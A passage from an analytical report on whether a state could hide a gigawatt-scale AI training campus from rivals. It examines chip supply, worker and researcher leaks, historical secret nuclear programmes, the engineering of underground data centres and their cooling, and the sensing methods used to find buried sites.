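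American enforcement has been changing quickly. Nanos and colleagues describe a new export rule and further bills before Congress in early December 2026, including the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the same week, Rhodium Group describes a US choice between deals with China and stricter enforcement, but considers something in between more likely.

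These checks all depend on the builder using a rival's chips. Huawei would have no reason to report the location of its Ascend chips to Washington, and the US government could exempt its own project from any American scheme.

### An American project

A secret American project would be much harder to detect by counting chips than a Chinese one, because American companies design and buy so many of them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce chips worth 23 million H100e in 2026, against 880,000 for Huawei. At those rates, Nvidia would take about 19 days to produce the reference project's 1.2 million H100e, and Huawei about 16 months. Google's own chips could also supply the project in about eight weeks, since Epoch AI reports that shipments of them reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. No foreign estimate of American production is accurate enough to show a gap of that size.

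An American builder would have more trouble with money and people. The companies that own most of the chips have shareholders and publish their spending every quarter. The reference project's servers and networks would cost about $26 billion, equal to 24% of Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 or 36% of Meta's. A company could not easily spend that much without explaining it, so the government would probably have to pay through a secret budget.

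The supply chain also passes through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and through many companies that assemble and deliver servers. A Chinese service could recruit someone at any of them, whereas most of Huawei's remaining suppliers are in China, where foreign services find it harder to operate. Chinese intelligence may have already tried to get close to the industry. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the US government suspects a senior Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy, and that Nvidia opened an investigation in November 2026 into its chief executive's personal relationship with that executive. Even if the suspicion is wrong, someone with access to a supplier's order book could learn where a large shipment went, which estimates of total production can't show.

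## Hiring, leaks and spies: how earlier secret programmes were found

Thousands of people would know something about the reference project, including a clerk with access to a supplier's order book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists AI researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people investigators could interview. Most would know only part of the secret. An electrician would know the campus's location and rough size but perhaps not its purpose, while a researcher may know what the AI can do without having seen the building.

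### Building crews and operators

About 8,000 people have worked a total of 20 million hours at the first Stargate campus in Abilene, according to Oracle figures in Chow (2026), *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*. That is an average of 2,500 hours each, or about ten months at the 60 hours a week that one electrician there described. If labour scales with IT power, the reference project would take about 24 million hours and nearly 10,000 people, only some of whom would be on site at any one time. One electrical contractor, Rosendin, had about 1,800 workers at Abilene at its peak, according to Construction Digest.

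Two electricians at Abilene spoke anonymously to Chow about conditions there, even though they had signed confidentiality agreements. Official records contained more details. The sheriff's office had logged 14 emergency calls from the site since December 2024, federal safety reports described three workers with broken legs, and two delivery drivers sued contractors over injuries. A state could seal such records and block the lawsuits, but it would still have to treat the injured somewhere and send thousands of workers home afterwards.

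A simple model shows why numbers matter. If each of n people has a probability p of tipping off a rival in any year, and the project lasts t years, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If 10,000 people know about the site for two years and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of telling a rival, the chance of at least one leak is 86%. With 500 people, it is 10%. Nobody knows each person's true chance of telling a rival, which matters just as much as the number of people. If it were one in 100,000 per year, the chance of at least one leak among 10,000 people would be only 18%. These figures also assume that people decide independently, but fear or patriotism can silence a whole workforce at once.

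A builder can lower p by using soldiers, housing them on site and cutting them off from the outside world. The Manhattan Project did much of this at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), scientists and their families lived in government housing there, and officials monitored all their communication with outsiders. Modern secure sites also ban phones and fitness trackers. In January 2018, analysts noticed that a public map from the fitness app Strava showed running routes inside military bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

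Far fewer people would know about the campus after construction. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) puts the staff of a large data centre at dozens to a few hundred, in some cases less than a tenth of the construction workforce. The early plans for Abilene called for 57 permanent employees, and Microsoft had 325 across all its data centres in Texas, according to Gizmodo. A campus running large training jobs would probably need more, because such jobs currently require a great deal of hands-on maintenance, according to Teague and colleagues. They also point out that staff coming and going would look unremarkable at a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building. A rival relying on loose talk would therefore have its best chance during construction.

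### Suppliers

The companies that make generators, transformers and cooling equipment would also notice a project of this size. If it used air-cooled chillers, it would need about 600, and the sales staff, fitters and drivers who supplied them would know where they went. A builder could split the order among front companies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes smugglers of nuclear equipment who do this and also forge documents, but argues that they still leave traces in public trade data.

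Other customers might also notice slower deliveries. Harris and Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI expect delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers to "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts equipment to its own data centres, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. This would be weak evidence of a secret campus, because delivery times are already long while companies everywhere build data centres. Harris and Harris also suggest that China might hold back parts to slow its rivals' repairs. Whatever the cause, a delay would not reveal where the equipment had gone.

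### A small pool of researchers

Researchers are fewer than builders but much easier to identify. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the people whom companies publicly credited with well-known models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, excluding Microsoft staff) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
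| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But a secret project that drew on such teams would have to recruit people whose names, former colleagues and specialities were already public. A rival could watch for researchers who stopped publishing, missed their usual conferences or left for an employer they would not name. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes this kind of search, with agencies first identifying the people and organisations likely to take part in a covert project and then investigating them. Financial records might reveal unexplained hiring, and agents posing as recruiters might find out who was willing to join.

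China's recent travel restrictions show how hard it can be to interpret changes in researchers' behaviour. In March 2025 the government reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). By May 2026 it required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). In September it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this is not a blanket ban and that such controls previously applied mostly to academics, scientists in sensitive fields and executives of state companies. New rules that took effect on 15 September also let the government bar citizens from leaving if they break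 export-control laws in ways that might endanger industrial or technological security.

The stated aim of these restrictions is to keep technology and expertise from leaking to the United States, and officials became more anxious after Meta agreed to buy the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The restrictions are not evidence of a secret project, but they could help hide one. If only a secret project's staff stopped travelling, their absence would expose them, but they would attract little attention among hundreds of other restricted researchers. The restrictions also give foreign services fewer chances to approach researchers abroad. But a rival that stole the list of restricted people would learn whom Beijing considered most important.

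An American project would have trouble keeping its researchers quiet. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They call Silicon Valley gossip a "surprisingly reliable" guide to what comes next in AI. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and parts of their report are redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Isolating researchers, as the Manhattan Project did at Los Alamos, might also drive them away. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, replied that only small groups working directly on the most advanced models would need the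 strictest security.

The number of people who need to know is also likely to fall. Baker and colleagues warn that a builder could confine the work to a small, well-vetted and closely watched group, and that AI systems could take over much of the engineering. Insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was writing up to half of one company's code in February 2025, and it now writes most of the code at the leading companies. AI cannot yet pour concrete or install chillers, so automation hides a project's progress far better than its location.

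### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project offers some evidence on how well such precautions work. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, about 13 times as many as would build the reference project. The US Army ran it from August 1942 and kept it secret from the American public until the bombing of Hiroshima three years later. Germany never grasped its scale. Secret recordings of captured German physicists show that several at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

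The Soviet Union knew about the effort almost from the start. By the autumn of 1941, its agents in London had passed on a British study that judged a uranium bomb feasible. Its agents inside the American project later included Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos. Both were communists who had volunteered, so Soviet intelligence did not have to find them. Soviet agents delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Moscow that the design was not an American trick. The first Soviet bomb copied it. American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, so for years the builders did not know how much their rival knew.

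Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, detected the project without any secret source. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. While serving with the air force in Voronezh in early 1942, Flyorov visited the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found nothing about fission in the latest American journals, and the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on it. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers from Germany. Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942 that the silence meant secret work on a bomb was under way.

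His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet leaders already had better evidence from London. It also revealed nothing about where the work was being done or how far it had got. But a gap in the literature was enough for one well-informed outsider to infer the project's existence and purpose. A modern builder could avoid such a gap by having its researchers keep publishing minor or outdated results.

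The project and its enormous workforce were the same for Germany and the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet Union had sympathisers inside the project and a network to carry their reports. In the leak model, p therefore depends on the rival as well as on the builder's security.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors as well as from foreign intelligence. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, it had to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began secret work on enriching uranium, the process that makes it usable in a bomb. Some of this work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors were visiting.

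American agencies knew that Iraq was trying to buy parts for centrifuges, a common type of machine for enriching uranium. They missed its larger enrichment effort, which used electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete. The US Air Force's official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* records that American planners had only two nuclear targets on their list when the war began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites involved in the programme.

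The electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya misled people who looked at it from above. David Kay, who led some of the inspections, later wrote that Iraq had hidden the plant's power and water supplies and kept visible security low to make it seem unimportant. An Iraqi engineer who reached American forces after the war told them about the electromagnets. In June 1991, when the programme had been secret for about nine years, inspectors chased a convoy of trucks and photographed the equipment on board while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

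Iraq's invasion of Kuwait contributed a great deal to the discovery of its nuclear programme. The invasion led to a war, and defeat forced Iraq to admit inspectors with special powers. Without the war, there might also have been no defector. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite routine inspections.

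### Natanz and Fordow

Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret for much less time. Construction began around 2001, and in August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced the site at a press conference in Washington. Commercial satellite images soon showed large halls that builders were about to cover with earth. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. Iran argued that it had not yet been required to declare the plant because it contained no nuclear material.

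The opposition group usually gets the credit, but Baker finds it more likely that American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA first. Intelligence services have good reason to let others take the credit, because revealing their own role might expose an agent or a broken code. Public accounts of how a secret was discovered are therefore less reliable than accounts of the secret itself.

Iran built a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It disclosed the plant to the IAEA in a letter on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known about it. According to a report that Baker cites, Iran sent the letter only after learning that Western intelligence had found the plant. American officials said they had followed the site for several years before the announcement.

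Iran said that construction had begun in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had commercial satellite images showing work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Unlike the size of an AI campus, the plant's size gave a clue to its purpose. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a nuclear power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

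Satellites photographed Syria's secret nuclear reactor, but analysts could not identify it. Syria began building it around 2001 at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, with help from North Korea. According to a briefing that American intelligence officials gave in April 2008, the builders added extra walls and a false roof so that it no longer resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, on which they had based it. They drew cooling water from the river through buried pipes, so the site needed no cooling tower. The site also had no obvious air defences to attract attention.

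American analysts were already looking for joint projects between Syria and North Korea, and had noticed the building but could not tell what it was. In the spring of 2007 Israel showed them photographs from inside it. Later press accounts say Israeli agents had copied the photographs from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official who was visiting Vienna. They showed the top of a reactor that closely matched Yongbyon's. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had started up.

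The secret had lasted about six years. Even with photographs of the interior, American intelligence had high confidence that the building held a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor. A rival with pictures from inside an AI campus would have much the same problem, because it could count the cabinets but still not know what the computers were doing.

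### India's nuclear tests

India concealed preparations for a single event, a nuclear test. In late 1995 American satellites spotted activity at its test site at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed an Indian official a satellite photograph to press the government not to test, and India held off. But the meeting also taught Indian officials what American analysts could see and which signs they looked for.

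When a new Indian government approved nuclear tests in April 1998, the engineers used their knowledge of when satellites would pass over to hide the preparations. They worked mostly at night and returned heavy machines to the same parking places each morning, so that pictures taken by day would show no change. They shaped the sand they had dug up to look as if the wind had blown it. Senior scientists travelled under false names and wore army uniforms at the site. India set off the first explosions on 11 May, and the US government learned of them from the Indian prime minister's announcement.

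Retired admiral David Jeremiah led an official review of the failure. He blamed too few human sources, poor use of the available satellite pictures, and a shared assumption that India's new leaders would see the risks of testing as Americans did. The leaders' party had openly campaigned on making India a nuclear power.

India had important advantages over the builder of an AI campus. Workers had dug the main shafts years earlier, so the final preparations took only about a month and involved few people. They could also return equipment to where it had stood the day before, but the builder of a campus could not hide a finished building this way.

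### Which evidence exposed them

| Programme | Time hidden | What exposed it | Role of aerial or satellite imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from the Soviet Union | Almost none | Agents; silence in journals | None |
| Manhattan Project, from Germany | The whole war | American announcement | None |
| Iraq | About 9 years | Defector, then inspectors | Missed most of the sites before the war |
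| Natanz | Up to about 2 years | Intelligence tip or exiles | Confirmed the site |
| Fordow | Unclear | Western intelligence | Dated the construction |
| Al Kibar | About 6 years | Photographs from inside | Showed the building but not its purpose |
| India's 1998 tests | About a month | Indian announcement | Caught the 1995 preparations, missed those of 1998 |

People supplied the decisive evidence in most of the cases where a rival found out before the builder was ready. Imagery worked best when analysts already knew where to look and what to look for, as they did at Pokhran in 1995. Intercepted messages may have played a larger part than the table shows, since governments rarely admit to reading them. The CIA's analysis of the Urals power grid shows that the evidence can also come from outside the programme.

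Baker finds the same reliance on people across a wider set of cases. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear sites in four countries, and its routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Early safeguards repeatedly missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria because their designers had concentrated on sites that governments declared.

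According to Baker, all of these weapons programmes nevertheless ended or came to light before they produced a bomb. North Korea did build one, but only after announcing its withdrawal from the treaty. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA introduced stronger agreements that let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Baker considers these agreements almost untested against secret enrichment plants or reactors. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while under such an agreement, and inspectors detected undeclared activities there.

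A less reassuring example is Russia's development of a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty about five years after development began. Baker still judges American monitoring adequate, because the missile may not have been recognisable as a violation until late in its testing, and Russia had deployed fewer than 100 some years later. A five-year delay would matter more with AI, because the reference project could go from bare ground to full operation in less time.

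### How far the comparison holds

Historians can't count secret weapons programmes that never came to light, such as one that a country abandoned before destroying the files. Baker gives two reasons to think that such cases are few. States want nuclear weapons for deterrence and prestige, both of which are greater when others know about the weapons, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten countries widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa did not announce them promptly. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

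The argument from deterrence and prestige is weaker for AI. A state could use an advanced AI for research, hacking or weapons design without telling anyone, and it wouldn't need a test explosion to show that the system worked. Announcing the project might also invite sabotage. The record of exposed nuclear programmes may therefore make secret AI projects look less likely to stay secret than they are.

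The physical differences between earlier secret sites and a gigawatt campus mostly favour the rival. The building at Al Kibar was less than 50 metres on each side, so more than a thousand like it would fit on the Abilene campus. The 3,000 centrifuges planned for Fordow would have needed at most a few megawatts. A gigawatt campus also needs far more people and activity than a small secret store of nuclear weapons. The National Academies judge that satellites and other remote sensors would probably miss such a store, partly because it needs so little of either.

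But a nuclear site, once found, is much more incriminating than a data centre. States generally have no peaceful reason to hide a reactor or an enrichment plant, as Baker notes, whereas a company might keep an ordinary data centre quiet for commercial reasons. Nuclear work also leaves traces. Inspectors who sampled three suspected sites in Iran found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Chips leave no such residue, and no treaty obliges an AI builder to admit inspectors.

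Insiders would therefore matter even more for judging an AI project's purpose than they did for nuclear programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using whistleblower programmes alongside other ways of finding hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use, but uncertain in their effect, which depends heavily on how many people know and how loyal they are. The most effective programmes involve regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, which a hostile builder would never allow. A rival service would have to depend on people like Fuchs and Hall, who came forward on their own, or on a mistake like the one that exposed Al Kibar.

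## Putting the data centre underground

Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, and a state with a secret AI campus might do the same. Rock would hide the data halls, their construction, and the generators and cooling machinery that open-source analysts look for. It would also protect the computers from attack. But the campus would still have to draw more than a gigawatt of electricity and release the same amount of heat.

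### The case for burial

Strategists disagree about burial mainly because of the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, which works only if rivals can find and hit the computers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that underground sites might let a state develop advanced AI in relative secrecy, and that hardened ones would be difficult to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Neither essay includes a detailed engineering analysis.

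Recent wars have given governments another reason to bury data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In October Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex within a week. Replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). Russia's digital development ministry now recommends underground sites or bunkers for any data centre whose loss could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more. It also wants data centres to be less visible from the air. Russia's largest internet provider, Rostelecom, is discussing a joint underground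 site with the mining company Nornickel, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). If governments start burying ordinary data centres for safety, a buried one will be weaker evidence of a secret AI project.

A data centre is also easier to repair underground than on the seabed, although the seabed makes cooling easy. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, training on the reference project's 480,000 chips would be interrupted about every six minutes. Technicians can walk into a tunnel to replace a cable, but on the seabed they would first have to raise a sealed capsule to the surface.

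### Digging the halls

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 2,000 square metres for a 10-megawatt data centre implies 200,000 square metres for a gigawatt. If the halls were eight metres high, they would take up 1.6 million cubic metres. Adding half as much again for access tunnels, transformers and pipes gives 2.4 million cubic metres of rock to remove.

Broken rock typically takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the builder would have to dispose of about 3.6 million cubic metres of spoil. A heap 20 metres high would cover 18 hectares, or about 25 football pitches. The rock would weigh about 6.5 million tonnes. Moving it in 30-tonne trucks over two years would require one truckload every five minutes, day and night.

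A builder could dig less by packing the equipment more tightly. If each of the 6,700 cabinets took up ten square metres, including its share of the aisles and power equipment, the halls would need only 67,000 square metres of floor. If everything else shrank in proportion, the spoil would fall to about 1.2 million cubic metres.

Engineers have dug on this scale before. The builders of Dinorwig, a 1.7-gigawatt hydroelectric station inside a Welsh mountain, removed about 12 million tonnes of rock. At China's Baihetan dam, sixteen one-gigawatt generators stand in caverns on both banks of the river. Cost would not be a serious obstacle. Even at $500 per cubic metre, digging out 2.4 million cubic metres would cost $1.2 billion, about 3% of the reference project's capital cost.

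Digging would take time, however. Ten crews each removing 500 cubic metres of rock a day would need about 16 months. Other workers could fit out the first halls while digging continued, but the project would probably still start operating later than one on the surface.

A builder could use the spoil in roads or concrete, dump it in an old quarry, or start with a mine that already had large chambers. Teague and colleagues suggest passing the work off as mining or civil engineering. That cover story would explain the trucks and the spoil heap, but the site would still need tunnel entrances (portals) large enough for transformers that weigh hundreds of tonnes. It would also need roads to the portals, a power supply and somewhere to release its heat.

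### Getting the heat out

The flow of air or water needed to remove heat is:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per cubic metre × temperature rise)

A cubic metre of water absorbs about 4.2 million joules for each degree it warms, while a cubic metre of air absorbs only about 1,200. Removing a gigawatt of heat therefore takes 55,000 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C, but only 24 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C.

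At ten metres a second, the outgoing air would need shafts with a total cross-section of about 5,500 square metres, or 70 shafts each ten metres across. Fresh air coming in would need as many again. If the fans had to overcome a resistance of 1,000 pascals, they would use at least 55 megawatts. Surface openings on this scale would defeat much of the purpose of burying the data centre.

Water is far more practical, because one pipe four metres across can carry away a gigawatt of heat. The reference project would need 29 to 34 cubic metres per second to remove its full 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts if the water warmed by 10°C. Letting the water warm by 20°C would halve the flow but make the discharge easier to spot in a thermal image.

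The surrounding rock could not absorb the heat fast enough. Warming a cubic metre of rock by 20°C takes about 44 million joules, so a day's heat at one gigawatt would warm about two million cubic metres. A mountain contains plenty of rock, but heat penetrates only about ten metres into it in a year. Halls with 200,000 square metres of floor, each 20 metres wide, would have about 560,000 square metres of rock surface. If that surface stayed 20°C warmer than the rock deep behind it, it would absorb heat at about 50 megawatts after a day but less than 3 megawatts after a year.

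Underground water would help for longer, but still not for long enough. Iron Mountain's data centre in Pennsylvania is 67 metres down in a former limestone mine, where the temperature is about 11°C. According to the Springfield News-Sun's *Could abandoned mines, waste‑heat recycling make massive new data centers more sustainable?*, the cool surroundings and an underground lake reduce its need for mechanical cooling. But a gigawatt of heat would warm even ten million cubic metres of still water by 10°C in less than five days.

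An underground data centre's need for cooling also weakens its protection from attack. If bombs cut off the cooling water and all the heat went into the air of the larger halls, that air would warm by about half a degree per second. Water in the pipes and the equipment itself would slow the warming, but the computers would soon have to shut down. An attacker could therefore stop the project without breaking through the rock, although the chips would probably survive and the builder could restart them after repairs.

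### Rivers, lakes and distant cooling plants

The best place to release the heat would be a large body of moving water. The table gives rough estimates of how much each gigawatt would warm several bodies of water once the heat had mixed in. The river figures use average flows, and the lake figures assume that each square metre of surface sheds about 35 watts for every degree of warming.

| Where the heat goes | Warming per gigawatt |
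|---|---|
| A river like the Thames near London (65 cubic metres per second) | 3.7°C |
| A river like the Rhine at the Dutch border (2,200 cubic metres per second) | 0.1°C |
| A lake of 10 square kilometres | 3°C |
| A lake of 100 square kilometres | 0.3°C |

Waste heat released into a small river or lake would show up in thermal images, especially in winter. A large river could hide the heat, but only after the warm water had mixed with the rest, so the builder would have to spread the outflow across the riverbed. A coastal site could release the warm water through a deep outlet in a strong current.

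Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a military complex under construction in southwest Beijing could hide an AI campus. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, or six square kilometres, and shows signs of underground work. Webster argues that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. But only a very large lake could mask a gigawatt of heat, and a small one would be more likely to reveal it. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site.

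A builder without suitable water nearby could pump hot water from the data halls to cooling towers several kilometres away. Pumping would take little power, because water moving at two metres a second through a pipe four metres in diameter loses little pressure. Two ten-kilometre tunnels, one for each direction, would add about 240,000 cubic metres to the excavation. A rival might then find the cooling towers without connecting them to the halls, as could have happened with Colossus 2, whose power station and data halls are separate. But the builder would still need something to explain the towers, such as an existing power station.

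The waste heat could also warm homes. Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025) describes an underground data centre in Helsinki that heats thousands of homes. If a home's heat demand averages 1.5 kilowatts over the year, 1.2 gigawatts would supply 800,000 homes. Very few cities could use that much heat, and none would need most of it in summer. The heating network's engineers would also know how much heat they were receiving.

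An underground hydroelectric station might be the best site. It would already have caverns, high-voltage equipment and roads, and building it would explain the excavated rock. A station generating a gigawatt from a 100-metre drop would pass about 1,100 cubic metres of water a second, which a gigawatt of heat would warm by only about 0.2°C. The builder would still have to explain the missing electricity and cope with dry seasons, when both power and cooling would fall.

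Generating the power underground with nuclear reactors would avoid the air intakes and hot exhaust of gas turbines, but it would make the heat problem worse. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts, though not easily. The reference project would need at least six reactors of 200 megawatts each. A reactor typically releases about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, so the site would have to shed at least 3.6 gigawatts of heat instead of 1.2. Removing that heat would take about 86 cubic metres of water a second.

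### Data centres already underground

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mine on Norway's west coast, shows that a large underground data centre can work. In 2023 it increased its available power from 20 to 80 megawatts by connecting to the regional 132-kilovolt network, according to Datacenter Forum. The operator put the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. A secret builder could also put its transformers underground, but a high-voltage line would still lead to the mountain.

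Heat exchangers cool the mine by passing heat from the fresh water circulating through its halls to the fjord's cold seawater, without mixing the two. BeBeez reports that there are twelve heat exchangers, each with a capacity of 7.5 megawatts. The reference project would need at least 160. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* describes 14 underground "streets" leading off a 300-metre avenue. It also reports the operator's claim that reusing the mine cuts construction costs to 40–50% of an above-ground data centre's.

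The Lefdal mine's existing chambers cover 120,000 square metres, according to Business Norway, more than the 67,000 that the reference project would need with tightly packed cabinets. However, Lefdal's power supply is only a fifteenth of the project's 1.2-gigawatt minimum. A state with a suitable mine might therefore do little digging for the halls but still have to build a new power supply and a cooling system more than ten times as large as Lefdal's.

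In Guizhou, in southwest China, the technology company Tencent has put part of a data centre inside a hill. The site can hold 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in tunnels, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). Neither China Daily nor the South China Morning Post gives a power figure. If the tunnel servers used 500 watts each, they would need 25 megawatts, or 2.5% of the reference project's IT power. AI servers could use much more power in the same space, but only with a larger electricity supply and more cooling.

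The tunnels cover about 30,000 square metres of a 470,000-square-metre complex. China Daily says the complex is so covered in vegetation that it looks like natural caves from a distance. It is easier to recognise up close because the hillside has five entrances about 15 metres high, which Chinese state television has shown. Tencent was not trying to keep the site secret. DatacenterDynamics says that operators around the world consider bunker-style sites for their physical security and steady temperatures.

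These examples suggest that burial is much easier for a project divided into small sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 AI chips. With Blackwell chips, each cluster would use about 10 megawatts of IT power and need roughly 2,000 square metres of floor. A pipe about 40 centimetres across could carry its cooling water. Even air cooling would need only about 55 square metres of shaft for the air flowing in each direction. The US military is also interested in small buried sites. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reports that two companies have partnered and plan to use a truck-mounted drilling rig to install AI computers underground.

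But the reference project would need 96 such clusters. Its builder would have to find or dig 96 cavities, staff all of them and connect them well enough to train a single model across them. Each site would be harder to find, but a leak at any one of them could reveal that the project exists.

### How intelligence services look for tunnels

Analysts searching for buried sites usually start with the surface, where they look for new tunnel entrances, roads that end at a hillside, ventilation openings and growing spoil heaps. Pictures taken from different angles let them measure a heap's volume, which puts an upper limit on how much rock the builder could have removed and left there. They can't tell from the heap whether the rock came from a data centre, an ammunition store or a mine.

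Radar satellites can also measure ground movements of a few millimetres by passing over the same place repeatedly and comparing the timing of the returning waves, a method called interferometry. This works well above shallow tunnels in soft ground, which often cause the surface to sink, but deep caverns in strong rock may cause almost no movement. Radar would be more likely to detect the fresh spoil and truck tracks, because disturbed ground reflects the waves differently on each pass.

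Seismic sensors pick up vibrations from blasting and machinery. A tunnel blast typically uses a few hundred kilograms of explosive, but the worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests was designed for explosions of about a thousand tonnes. A rival would need sensors much closer to the site, and even then the blasts could be mistaken for those of an ordinary mine or quarry. Tunnel-boring machines avoid blasting.

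Once the campus was running, its pumps and transformers would vibrate continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten consider seismic sensing especially useful for underground sites hidden from satellites, but warn that damping the machinery could defeat it. The vibrations might also be hard to identify as a data centre's. Teague and colleagues point out that transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, as does equipment at many other industrial sites.

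Gravity sensing relies on the fact that a cavern has less mass than the rock it replaced, so gravity above it is slightly weaker. For a cavern of mass deficit M at depth d, the difference is roughly:

change in gravity = gravitational constant × M ÷ d²

Removing 6.5 million tonnes of rock from 200 metres down would reduce gravity at the surface by about one part in a million. The true figure would be somewhat lower because the halls would spread out sideways. A good portable instrument can detect a change a hundred times smaller, so someone walking over the site with one could probably find the cavern if they could separate its effect from that of the natural geology. At a satellite 500 kilometres up, the effect would be about six million times weaker, which is far too small to measure.

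Scher and Thiergart note that geophysical sensing already helps to detect underground construction, but the public record suggests that intelligence services also rely heavily on luck and informants. South Korean forces, who knew which narrow strip of land to search, found four North Korean tunnels beneath the border between 1974 and 1990. A patrol found the first after seeing steam rise from the ground, and a defector's information helped to locate the third. These tunnels were only a metre or two across, which made them much harder to detect than a gigawatt campus would be. The public record is also incomplete, because services rarely publish their successes and outsiders cannot count the tunnels that went undetected.

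A rival could find an excavation without learning what it is for. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, where satellites had photographed large-scale digging. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels, which the US government concluded was unsuitable for the kind of reactor it had feared. A rival that suspected an underground AI campus could make the same mistake, and would be unlikely to get permission to look inside.

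### What a rival could still measure

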